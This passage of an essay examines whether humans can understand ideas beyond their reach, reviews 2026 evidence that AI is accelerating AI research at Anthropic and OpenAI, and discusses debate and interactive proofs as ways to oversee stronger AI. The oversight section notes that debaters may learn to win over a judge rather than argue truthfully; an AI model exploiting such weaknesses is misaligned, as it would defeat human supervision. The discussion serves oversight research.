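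Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI's benefits and harms come when people deploy it, not when researchers develop it. A hospital doesn't have to keep up with every new model, because it can wait until it understands one well enough to use. But the people who defend the hospital's computers can't wait in this way, because they don't control when an attacker will start using a new model. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that the defences they recommend require Congress, federal agencies and many other bodies to work together, and that the American government has not been good at this.

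## Whether some ideas are beyond any human mind

If AI changes the world slowly, people will have longer to study what machines discover, but this helps only if human minds can grasp the discoveries. Vinge's dog would gain no human insight from a thousand years of thought, and we may be limited in the same way. Several philosophers and scientists have argued that some truths are permanently out of our reach. The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, disagrees, arguing that people can understand anything that can be explained.

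### Cognitive closure

In *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (1989), the philosopher Colin McGinn calls a type of mind "cognitively closed" to a theory if its ways of forming concepts can never lead it to understand that theory. Monkeys can grasp things that rats can't, and people can grasp things that monkeys can't, such as what an electron is. McGinn sees no reason why some other kind of mind couldn't grasp things that people can't. An idea could still be true even if no human could think it.

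A mind that can't grasp an explanation may still notice that something needs one. McGinn imagines a mind whose every idea is a copy of something it has perceived. It might watch water freeze and wonder why, but it could never think of atoms, because it has never perceived one. The world would always baffle it, even though freezing has an ordinary physical explanation. McGinn thinks people are in the same position when they ask how a brain produces consciousness.

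He took the general idea from the linguist Noam Chomsky, who distinguishes problems, which human minds are equipped to solve, from mysteries, which they are not. In a lecture at the Vatican, *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding* (2014), Chomsky argues that anyone who accepts that humans are animals should expect there to be mysteries. The genes that make an embryo grow arms and legs also prevent it from growing wings. Similarly, he thinks, whatever makes some concepts come easily to us must put others out of reach. Rats never learn a maze whose correct turns depend on prime numbers, however much training they get. Chomsky adds that what counts as a mystery depends on the species. Ants and bees navigate by instinct in ways that people can match only with instruments, and a differently built intelligence might wonder why we find our mysteries hard.

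The comparison with animals shows that minds can have permanent limits, so it is reasonable to suspect that ours has some. It doesn't show where they are, and several of McGinn's other comparisons suggest that apparent limits can be overcome. He suggests that we may be like five-year-olds trying to understand relativity, but five-year-olds can learn it when they are older. He asks whether anyone would have claimed that Cro-Magnons could know everything, but they belonged to our own species, and a Cro-Magnon baby brought up today would presumably learn physics at school. He also cites John Locke, who thought in the seventeenth century that the true science of matter was forever beyond us, though McGinn concedes that Locke now looks wrong.

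Newton's theory of gravity had the sun pulling on the earth across empty space, an idea Newton himself called "so great an Absurdity" that no competent thinker could believe it. Chomsky argues that physicists never made this idea intelligible, but got used to it and settled for understanding their theories instead of the world. General relativity later removed that absurdity, since in it gravitational effects travel through space at the speed of light, but few people find curved space-time any easier to picture.

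Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, argue that McGinn conflates two meanings of understanding: having a true theory of something and feeling that the theory makes sense. In quantum mechanics, a particle can be in two places at once. Perhaps no human will ever find that natural, yet physicists use the theory to describe particles accurately, and engineers use it to design lasers. Someone who can explain why a laser works and then design a better one understands it in the way that matters here, even if the theory always seems strange to them. Vlerick and Boudry conclude that bafflement is no evidence that a subject is beyond the human mind, though they do not claim to have shown that the mind has no limits.

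McGinn also argues from the limits of our own experience. A person blind from birth can't conceive of what red looks like, and no human can conceive of what echolocation is like for a bat. A full theory of how brains produce experience would have to cover the bat's experience, and McGinn doubts that anyone could understand that part of the theory without grasping the experience itself. If he is right, at least one subject is beyond our full understanding. But this limit concerns what experiences feel like, and engineers can design sonar without knowing how it feels to be a bat. A superintelligence might likewise have experiences that we can't imagine and still make medical discoveries that we can follow.

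### Yampolskiy's arguments

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that advanced AI will make some decisions it can't accurately explain, and that people won't understand some of the accurate explanations it does give.

Yampolskiy thinks every explanation of a complex decision trades accuracy against clarity. His example is a neural network that decides mortgage applications by weighing a hundred facts about each applicant. A list of all hundred facts and their weights would be accurate but would tell the applicant almost nothing. Giving only the two most important facts would be clear, but it would leave out 98 others that also counted.

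He supports this with a theorem about data compression. A useful explanation has to be shorter than a complete description of the system, he reasons, and it must not lose anything relevant. But some data can't be shortened without loss. There are eight strings of three binary digits, from 000 to 111, and only seven shorter strings, counting the empty one:

1 + 2 + 4 = 7

No method can give each of the eight three-digit binary strings its own shorter code. The same holds at any length n, because there are 2ⁿ binary strings of that length and only 2ⁿ − 1 shorter ones. Almost no strings can be shortened by much, and fewer than one in 500 can lose ten digits or more.

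The theorem is correct, but it covers all possible strings, and nearly all of those are noise. The things people want explained usually have some pattern. The first million digits of π look random, but a short program prints them all. A few laws and some starting positions are enough to calculate centuries of planetary motion. The counting argument shows that some things can't be shortened, but it gives no reason to think any of them are important.

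Something important may still be beyond any human mind. Geneticists have linked about 12,000 genetic variants to human height, most of them with tiny effects. A complete explanation of why one woman is taller than another may have to be a very long list. If the list can't be shortened, a superintelligence could keep more of it in mind at once, but it wouldn't know of any hidden reason that we were failing to grasp. Yampolskiy himself says that the difficulty remains when the listener is another AI.

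An explanation also doesn't have to include everything. Most people refused a bank loan want to know what would have changed the decision. "We would have said yes if you had asked for £10,000 less" can be true without mentioning the other 99 facts.

Yampolskiy also argues that a human brain has a finite number of possible states and that some possible minds have more. A person therefore can't have a separate brain state for every state of such a mind, and he concludes that no person could ever fully understand it. By that standard, nobody fully understands a box of large hard disks. If each of the brain's hundred trillion connections stores five bits, the brain holds about 60 terabytes. A few large disks hold more than that, so they have more possible states. Engineers know how the disks work anyway, because one description covers all of the states.

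Yampolskiy also argues that following an explanation takes a certain level of intelligence, which is why universities test applicants. He says an idea that required an IQ above 250 would be beyond everyone, since no one has scored that high. But IQ scores rank people against one another. On the usual scale, 250 is ten standard deviations above the average. About one person in 10²³ should score that high, and only about 10¹¹ people have ever lived. The lack of such scores is a result of how the scale works, and the scale doesn't measure how much intelligence an idea demands.

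Ideas can also become easier to understand. Yampolskiy accepts that it takes less intelligence to understand an idea than to come up with it. It took Newton and Leibniz to invent calculus, but many seventeen-year-olds now learn it, partly because later mathematicians and teachers found easier ways to present it. An idea that only a superintelligence could have found might become easier to understand too, particularly if the superintelligence is a good teacher.

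Yampolskiy also draws on Kurt Gödel, who proved that any consistent system of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. If explanations are like proofs, then some decisions have no explanation. Yampolskiy warns, however, that translating decisions into mathematical statements may not preserve their meaning. A machine that reasoned within the same axioms couldn't prove the unprovable statements either.

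Yampolskiy's most revealing argument compares kinds of computer. The simplest kind, a finite automaton, has a fixed amount of memory, so it can't check whether every opening bracket in a text has a closing one if too many are open at once. A Turing machine, which has unlimited memory, can check a text of any length. Yampolskiy thinks a superintelligence would be related to us in practice as a Turing machine is to a finite automaton. People can hold about seven items in short-term memory, so a machine that held a trillion would seem to have no limit. But he grants that people and superintelligent machines belong to the same class "theoretically, given infinite time", and Deutsch's argument starts from that point.

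### Deutsch's universality

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), Deutsch answers the astronomer Martin Rees, who had suggested that parts of reality may be beyond our brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch asks what our brains are supposed to lack. If they lack memory or speed, tools can add both, as pencil and paper have for centuries. If they lack something no tool could supply, then part of the world makes sense only to superhuman minds, and he considers that claim no better than a belief in gods.

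He set out the steps in *David Deutsch*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel:

1. The brain is a universal computer. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that one machine can do the work of any other by reading a description of it and imitating it step by step. With enough time and memory, a brain can likewise run any program that any computer can.
2. People can extend their time and memory. If someone builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, people can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking.
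3. Special hardware makes no difference. Suppose that love or mathematical insight depends on a particular part of the brain, and that someone was born without it. An artificial device could work out which signals that part would have sent, and send them.
4. Any remaining difference between minds is therefore in their software, and people can change their software by learning.

Deutsch thinks humans gained the ability to explain things in a single jump. On this view, any mind that can explain at all can understand anything that has an explanation, given enough time and memory. An AI that thought creatively would be a person like us, perhaps a much faster one.

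In *The Singularity Is Far* (2008), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson drew a similar conclusion from the theory of computation. He rejected the idea that future AIs would be as incomprehensible to us as we are to dogs. He wrote that computing power has a ceiling, which rules out machines as far beyond Turing machines as those are beyond finite automata, and that above a certain threshold every machine can simulate every other, only more slowly or more quickly. Theorists have described machines that would exceed the ceiling, but nobody knows how to build one. If humans have crossed the threshold and dogs haven't, then we could still follow history alongside a mind 10,000 times as fast as ours, though only "in extreme slow motion". Aaronson also guessed that human-level AI was many centuries away, which now looks very wrong, but the threshold argument doesn't depend on the date.

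It depends on the threshold for understanding being the same as the threshold for computing, which is doubtful. A home computer from 1980 was universal apart from its small memory, and it understood nothing. Deutsch doesn't think universal hardware is enough either. He told Patel that intricate enough changes to an ape's neurons could probably give it a fully human intellect. If so, the ape's brain is already a good enough computer, yet the ape can't understand quantum theory, so the difference between apes and people must be software. Aaronson's ceiling applies to what machines can compute, so it doesn't rule out software as far beyond ours as ours is beyond an ape's.

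Deutsch would answer that people, unlike apes, could learn the better software. That may be true, but it doesn't follow from universal computation. If a person could acquire a superhuman idea only after her brain was rewired, she could understand it only in the sense that apes can understand quantum theory. Schneider's worry about merging with machines would also apply, since whoever ended up with the idea might not be the same person.

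Patel doubted the single jump. He described a cat working out how to open a door by climbing on a counter and leaping onto the handle. He thought this showed a small amount of creativity, and that if creativity can be bounded in cats, it could be bounded in people. Deutsch replied that the cat was running an inherited program, sophisticated enough to cope with situations no cat had met before. He said a dog stuck in a bush just shakes itself until it gets free, because it has no concept of making things briefly worse to escape.

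### Whether a limit needs an explanation

Deutsch also argues that people who believe in a limit never explain why it exists. Anyone can say that any problem is too deep for us, so he counts that as a bad explanation. He does accept limits that have been proved, such as the mathematical result that almost all mathematical propositions are undecidable. But he doesn't think undecidability would stop us from understanding physics. If a law of nature contained an undecidable function, physicists could still write the function into the law and study its properties. They couldn't always calculate its value, so they would lose some predictions.

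It is fair to ask McGinn and Chomsky why some ideas would be beyond us, and apart from the argument about bats, they offer little more than the analogy with animals. But a chimpanzee can't understand quantum theory or explain why it can't, and if humans have a limit, we might be equally unable to explain it. Deutsch acknowledged to Patel that no experiment could prove his view wrong.

Chomsky replied to Deutsch that the search for better explanations may go on forever, but infinite does not mean limitless. English has infinitely many sentences, and none of them is in Greek. There are infinitely many whole numbers, but most real numbers, such as √2 and π, are not among them.

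The comparison with Greek seems to help Deutsch more than Chomsky. English speakers learn Greek all the time, often from grammar books in English. The comparison with numbers is better, because there are more real numbers than computer programs, so most real numbers have digits that no program could print. But a superintelligence that ran programs would face the same limit, as with the list of genetic variants.

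Deutsch also limits his claim to what is worth understanding. When the science journalist John Horgan asked him about consciousness, in *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch*, he answered that "nothing worth understanding will always remain a mystery". A long list with no pattern could be impossible to take in, and Deutsch could say that it contained nothing to understand. That answer wouldn't help someone whose medical treatment depended on the list.

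### Whether everyone could understand quantum computing

If people are universal explainers, then everyone with a healthy brain should be able to understand what the cleverest people understand. Patel challenged Deutsch on this by citing a national literacy survey in which about 21% to 24% of Americans scored at the lowest level. Patel described people at that level as unable to do things like add up a bank deposit slip, and asked whether they could understand quantum computing, the field Deutsch helped create.

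Deutsch thought that anyone could learn a subject such as quantum computing, except people with severe enough brain damage. He thought a difficulty affecting a quarter of the population must lie in software rather than in the brain. He mentioned a man who often says he would like to speak Mandarin and whose brain is capable of learning it, but who will never want to enough to do the work. Some of Deutsch's own relatives had to migrate to a very foreign country, and they quickly learned languages they had never wanted to speak. Learning quantum computing would involve much more than a new language for someone from a culture that thinks in terms of pride and fear instead of logic, but Deutsch saw no barrier in principle.

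Patel answered that the IQ scores of identical twins raised in different families correlate at about 0.8, roughly as closely as one person's scores on different days. A difference in hardware would easily explain this. Deutsch replied that correlations are everywhere, and that parents might be unknowingly responding to some trait that identical twins share.

That reply is hard to accept without some idea of what the trait is. But the twin evidence doesn't refute Deutsch's main claim, because a difference in test scores doesn't show that the lower scorer could never learn a subject. It is better evidence that people would differ in how easily they learn even if they were equally motivated. Suppose one person needs two years to understand quantum computing and another would need two hundred. Both can understand it in Deutsch's sense, but the second won't live long enough to do so.

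### Running a program and understanding it

A person with a pencil can carry out any calculation a computer can, given enough time. A language model with a trillion weights does about two trillion multiplications and additions for each word, or part of a word, it produces. Someone who did one of these every second, without sleeping, would finish the first word after about 63,000 years. She would have run the program correctly with no idea why the program produced that word. The philosopher John Searle made a similar point in 1980 with his "Chinese room", in which a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book.

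Pencils and computers extend what people can calculate without necessarily extending what they can understand. In *David Deutsch on the development and application of AI* (2022), an interview for the Dutch research organisation TNO, Deutsch distinguished between the two. He agreed that computers consider vastly more possibilities than people do. A chess computer considers billions, and a human player a few hundred at most. But he said that people "work from understanding". He also expected that AI systems could explain their diagnoses in ways people can follow.

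To understand an idea, a person has to hold its parts in mind together, and people can hold about seven things at a time. Each of those things can be very large, so the limit restricts understanding less than it seems to. A beginner at chess sees a king, a rook and three pawns, while a strong player sees a single castled position and has room for six more things. Mathematicians do the same when they name a structure that took fifty pages to define and then use the name as a single step.

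This works only if the idea divides into parts that people can learn separately. If ten thousand parts all depended on one another and no group of them made sense alone, people couldn't simplify the idea by naming groups of parts, and notes on paper wouldn't help much. Deutsch's remedy, more memory, would have to go inside the head. A machine with room for a trillion items might still work out how the parts fit together. This is the most plausible version of a limit on human understanding, and it doesn't require a special human blind spot or anything supernatural. Nobody has shown whether important ideas of this sort exist.

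### Impossible, or only too long

Some limits on human understanding come from the length of a life, while others would hold however long a person lived and however many notes she took. Vlerick and Boudry count only the second kind as cognitive closure, and Deutsch likewise separates what a computer can't do at all from what it lacks the time or memory to do. Neither side has proved its case on whether any idea is closed to us in principle. Yampolskiy's theorems apply to machines as much as to people, and the theorem behind Deutsch's argument is about computing rather than understanding.

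Vinge's strong claim, that we can't even imagine what follows the singularity, requires some ideas to be beyond any human mind in principle. The more modest claim, that people will lose the ability to follow what is happening, could be true without such a limit. A person who reads a hundred pages a day for sixty years gets through about 2.2 million pages. If an explanation ran to ten million pages and nobody could shorten it, no one would ever understand it, even if every page were easy.

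Aaronson's slow motion is a limit of this sort. A person thinking without sleep would take 27 years to repeat one day of thought at 10,000 times human speed, and so could repeat about two days of it between the ages of 20 and 75. Following the machine would be faster in practice, because people can understand a result without repeating all the thinking behind it. If studying a result took a hundredth as long as finding it, a person would need a hundred days to study one day of the machine's work, and could follow three or four days of it a year.

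Deutsch expects people to close this gap by using the machines' technology to speed up their own thinking. Patel doubted that anyone could expand a brain's memory and speed so easily, and today's brain implants give no evidence that it would be easy. Until someone can do it, how much people understand will depend on how short the explanations are and which ones they choose to study.

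## How much AI is now speeding up its own development

People can fall behind machines even if they are capable of understanding every idea, and how far behind they fall depends on how fast the machines improve. In the growth model, AI speeds up its own development as it does more of the research. For years outsiders could test this only with surveys, small trials and released models' test scores. In autumn 2026 they got better evidence from inside Anthropic and OpenAI.

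### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models. It accepts free access to models from AI companies but no payment, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). Between August and October, its staff spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use, and interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees.

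METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3.

The public evidence on how much AI is speeding up its own development is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), other ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. To explain the 1.4 figure, METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that other developers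 may tune their models more closely to the tests.

The result also depends on models that Anthropic has not released. The released models alone could support the argument that there was a single jump, when Claude Mythos arrived, and no lasting change of pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the internal models make this argument hard to maintain. Adding them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, and an Anthropic document six weeks earlier had put it at 1.5 or more. The three figures are successive estimates of the same change, made as data on newer models came in, so their rise is not itself an acceleration.

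A bigger limitation is that the index covers only tasks with clear answers. Models could start improving twice as fast at those tasks while improving no faster at choosing research projects. The tests are also becoming less useful, because a model that already gets nearly everything right has little room to show improvement. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports the same difficulty with METR's evaluations of public models.

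### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. On the simplest reading, this means that AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast as before, compared with 1.9 times when all causes are included. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation does not explain the acceleration.

Readers can't check the 80% figure because Anthropic, which had the right to redact anything non-public, removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it.

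A doubling of overall progress would require a much larger increase in research work. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted material, sets out the reasoning in three steps (Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*):

1. Models improve through better algorithms and through more training computation. If only the algorithms speed up, they have to speed up by more than the total does. Should algorithms normally supply half of the progress, they must improve three times as fast to double it. Should they supply two-thirds, 2.5 times is enough.
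2. Better algorithms come from researchers' work and from computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and the computing power stays the same, progress rises only with the square root of the work. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra takes a two- to threefold gain in algorithms, which needs four to nine times as much work.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so researchers need still more help to maintain the pace. Cotra's rough answer is that AI now makes them about ten times as productive.

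Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelve times, but people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In METR's 2025 trial, which Willison described, 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, yet afterwards believed it had made them faster. In May 2026, METR (2026) also criticised a staff survey that Anthropic had used in a risk report, because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. AI tools have improved greatly since the 2025 trial, so its result is weak evidence of how much they speed up work today, but it is still a good reason not to rely on the staff's estimate.

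Tadepalli disputes METR's 80%. In Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, the argument is that a company whose researchers suddenly have more ideas to test will also give them more computing power to test them with. METR ruled out the computing power used to train models, which is a different thing. Tadepalli uses a model in which

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research computing^0.45

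Suppose AI makes researchers four times as productive. With the same computing power, software progress becomes 4^0.55, or about 2.1, times as fast. If the company also quadruples its computing power, progress becomes four times as fast, and 45% of the gain (on a logarithmic scale) comes from the extra computing power. Applying the same split to METR's estimate cuts AI's share from 80% to 44%.

The calculation assumes that extra computing power doesn't get more expensive as a company uses more. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, reports that AI would regain its 80% only if the cost of extra computing rose about 2.5-fold with every doubling.

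Even if Tadepalli is right, one could credit AI with the whole gain, since Anthropic would have had less reason to add the computing power without it. How the gain divides between AI and computing power matters more for what happens next. A better model can be used to develop its successor at once, but more computing power requires chips, which Anthropic has to buy or divert from training and customers. The division also changes Cotra's calculation. If computing power for experiments grew in step with researchers' productivity, a threefold speed-up in algorithms would need only three times as much research work, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find.

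### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this kind of acceleration. The threshold is met when the company observes, or expects, two years of progress at the old pace in a single year. AI must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the speedup, and the trend must seem likely to bring further acceleration if it continues.

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models", rather than on what it had observed from current ones. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that the day before, the company had published an assessment that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the assessment concerns a particular model, while the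 filing concerns the direction of the research.

Judging by expectation is sensible when the evidence arrives late. A model's test scores reflect research its developers finished months earlier, and Anthropic admitted in the filing that it had once noticed an acceleration only after it had happened. But outsiders can't assess Anthropic's forecast, because Anthropic didn't state in the filing how much acceleration it expects or when.

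In August, Anthropic reported an acceleration below its threshold of a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company had already crossed that threshold by 15 July, although most of the researchers involved, at both organisations, leaned towards thinking that it had not. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private version of Anthropic's report, but the measurement is too uncertain to distinguish 1.97 from 2.

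### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) counts the time that AI agents spend on tasks. By mid-August, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work in the research organisation. Before June, they had run for less time than people worked. The number of experiments per researcher was also the highest since counting began in January 2025, though researchers had much more computing power too.

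These figures measure activity, so they include agent runs that achieve nothing. OpenAI therefore also used an AI classifier to estimate how long each task would take a person and whether the agent had succeeded. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) updated the figures. In October, agents completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23% in March.

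Success rates varied widely around the average. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but failed at 75% of those that involved writing inference code, the software that runs a finished model (Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). Longer tasks also need more supervision. In the six months before the September report, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

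The rise from 23% to 46% is an imperfect measure of improvement because researchers choose which tasks to hand over. As they learn what agents are good at, the success rate can rise even if the agents stay the same. It can also stay flat while the agents improve, if researchers hand over harder tasks. OpenAI found that researchers were increasingly delegating higher-level and longer work, so the agents may have improved more than the rise indicates.

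Less formal evidence may be more telling. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. A researcher who gets an immediate answer from an agent no longer loses a day waiting for a colleague, regardless of how well the agent does on other tasks.

OpenAI doesn't expect overall progress to rise as fast as these figures. People still choose the research priorities and judge the results, and as agents take over other work, researchers will spend more of their time on the tasks agents do badly.

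### More code and more software

Anthropic reported in 2026 that its staff were producing about eight times as much code as before. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, tried to estimate how much more productive this makes researchers. If they used to spend half their time on code, and a line of new code is worth as much as a line of old code, then under one standard economic model they are √8, or about 2.8, times as productive. Kwa found that productivity more than doubled in every model he tried, though some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions.

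The assumption about the value of a line of code is the weak one. When code takes little effort to write, people write programs they would not have bothered with before. One response to Kwa was that programmers now test more product ideas but find good ones about as often as they used to. *My picture of the present in AI*, written in the first half of 2026, put the speed-up in research engineering at Anthropic and OpenAI at only about 1.6 times, up from 1.4 at the start of the year.

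Evidence from the wider software industry supports the doubters. In 2026 Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI increased coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match. People still have to decide what a program should do, review it, fix it and persuade others to use it. Only part of this applies to an AI company's research, since a tool that speeds up one internal experiment is useful even if it is never released. But more code does not guarantee that the experiment is worth running.

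### How researchers estimate r

Whether today's speed-up can feed on itself depends largely on whether r, the returns to research in the growth model, is above 1.

Estimating r requires data on how efficiency and research effort have changed over time. Efficiency is usually measured by the computing power a program needs to reach a fixed level of performance. Research effort is measured by the number of researchers, papers or tests. Dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of research effort gives r.

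In 2024, researchers at the institute Epoch AI estimated that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given level had been halving about every eight months. If total research effort doubled every twelve months, r is 12/8, or 1.5, which implies an explosion. If it doubled every six months, r is 6/8, or 0.75, which implies a slowdown. The answer therefore depends on how one measures research effort, such as by counting only the staff of leading companies, including every academic author, or giving extra weight to the best researchers.

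The efficiency figure is uncertain too. Epoch's range for the halving time was 5 to 14 months. With research effort doubling every year, this range alone gives values of r from about 0.9 to 2.4.

Some fields have better records. Volunteers who develop the chess program Stockfish log their proposed changes and test them over thousands of games. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, Epoch AI, 2024) used this history to estimate r at about 0.8. Epoch's estimates for other kinds of software, such as image recognition, were mostly above 1. Davidson and Houlden (Forethought, 2025) used a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for AI software, with a central value of 1.2. Each doubling takes 2.8 times as long as the last if r is 0.4, and 0.6 times as long if r is 3.6.

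In all of these histories, researchers were also getting more computing power every year while the software improved. If some of the progress came from bigger experiments, the histories overstate how productive research would be on a fixed stock of chips, which is all it would have in an explosion driven by software alone.

### Whether computing power would stop a software explosion

To find out how much fixed computing power would matter, economists estimate the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. An elasticity of zero means that they can't replace each other at all, as with cars and drivers. Suppose that research work and computing power start out equally important, and that AI then multiplies the work while the computing power stays the same. A standard economic formula gives these speeds for software progress, before ideas get any harder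 to find:

| Elasticity of substitution | 10 times the research work | 100 times | Unlimited work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | no limit |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 35 | no limit |

Economists who study machines and workers in ordinary industries often find values around 0.5, which would rule out an explosion from software alone. Davidson argued in a 2025 essay for Forethought that AI research is more flexible, because researchers can run smaller experiments or choose them more carefully. He guessed a value between about 0.83 and 1.

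The two models in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* give opposite results from the same data, which cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Over that decade, computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and the companies used far more of it per researcher. Such a response indicates that computing power and researchers are good substitutes, and the first model gives an elasticity of substitution of 2.58.

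But the leading models also grew, so an experiment at full scale required much more computing power in 2024 than in 2014. The second model measures computing power by how many such experiments it can run. By that measure the companies had not shifted towards computing at all, and the elasticity is about zero. The disagreement is over whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments, and data from four companies over ten years can't settle it.

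METR's finding can't either. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That is some evidence against the top of the table, but Tadepalli's explanation is that Anthropic can add more computing power for research. If so, the finding doesn't show what would happen without the added computing power. If Cotra is right that AI has multiplied research work by about ten, the bottom three rows of the table predict speeds between 2.8 and 4.6, which are hard to tell apart with today's rough measurements. At a hundred times the work, they predict speeds between 6 and 35.

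### From a speed-up to an explosion

Suppose a company's models used to gain ten points a year on some index and now gain ten every six months. If each further ten points also takes six months, progress is faster than before but not accelerating. In an explosion, the next ten points might take five months, and the ten after that four. METR compared one average rate with another, so its estimate fits either case. Cotra's warning that a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year applies only if the gains compound.

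If AI did more of the work every month but progress stayed at twice the old rate, that could be a sign that falling returns were cancelling out the extra help.

To settle whether AI is speeding up its own development, researchers would have to measure how long each successive doubling of software efficiency takes, with research computing held constant or its growth subtracted. If the doublings keep getting shorter as AI does more of the research, progress is self-reinforcing.

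How soon anyone could detect an acceleration depends on r. Suppose AI did all the research, computing power were no obstacle and the first doubling took four months. With r = 2, the doubling time would halve after two doublings, or about seven months. With r = 1.2, it would halve only after six doublings, or about eighteen months. Each doubling would take just 11% less time than the last, a change far too small to see in data as noisy as METR's. Anthropic's internal estimates of algorithmic progress probably come closest to measuring this. METR saw them, but Bot Mutiny lists them among the evidence that Anthropic redacted.

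## Whether people can check conclusions they could not have reached

As AI does more of the research, people will receive conclusions that they didn't reach and perhaps never could have. They can still rely on those conclusions if they have a good way to check them, and checking is sometimes far easier than finding. In a 1903 lecture, the mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed on a blackboard that 2⁶⁷ − 1 equals 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287. Mathematicians had known for decades that the number wasn't prime, but nobody had found its factors. Cole reportedly spent three years of Sundays on the search, while anyone in his audience could check the result by hand that afternoon.

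A hard Sudoku can take an hour to solve, but anyone can confirm in a couple of minutes that each of the 27 rows, columns and boxes in a completed grid contains every digit once. Most computer scientists believe that for large enough puzzles of this kind, no method can find a solution nearly as fast as one can be checked. Checking loses this advantage when there is no solution to inspect, as when someone claims that a Sudoku has none. The obvious way to check that claim is to try every possibility.

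### Questioning a stronger mind

A checker can sometimes verify more by asking questions. Suppose you are colour-blind, and a friend tells you that two balls that look identical to you are red and green. You hold them behind your back, toss a coin to decide whether to swap them, then bring them out and ask her whether you did. She will be right every time if the colours differ, but if they don't, she can only guess, and her chance of guessing correctly twenty times in a row is 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. Twenty correct answers would therefore make you almost certain that the colours differ, even though you can't see the difference yourself.

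In an interactive proof, a weak verifier questions a prover who may be far more powerful and may be lying. In 1990 Adi Shamir, building on other people's work, proved that this method works for every problem in PSPACE, the large class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if solving them would take longer than the age of the universe.

Two rival provers can make the verifier's job simpler still. Suppose two AIs disagree about whether the first player can force a win in some board game. A game of 40 moves with 30 choices at each can go about 10⁵⁹ ways, far too many to examine. But the AIs can play one game in front of a judge, who only has to recognise who has won. If the first player can force a win, an AI that plays that side perfectly will win whatever its opponent does. Researchers proposed this kind of debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise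 AI. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) explains that if debates may grow longer, within limits, as problems get bigger, a judge can settle exactly the problems in PSPACE.

These results assume more than they seem to. The test with the balls fails if there is a mirror behind you, and a prover who can see the verifier's coin tosses can cheat in the same way. In a debate, the side with the truth has to argue it well. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) points out that the theory guarantees accurate supervision only once the debaters have finished learning how to win over the judge. The judge also has to get the last step right. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), formal analyses of debate treat the human's judgments as defining what is correct, so they leave out the case in which the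 human is mistaken. Unlike a board game, an argument about whether a treaty is wise has no rules that determine who has won.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Mathematics comes closest to meeting these conditions, and it provided a major example in November 2026. The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann formulated in 1859, is that all the zeros of the zeta function, apart from some trivial ones, lie on a single line. The function encodes the prime numbers, and if the hypothesis is true, the number of primes up to any given size stays as close as possible to its expected value.

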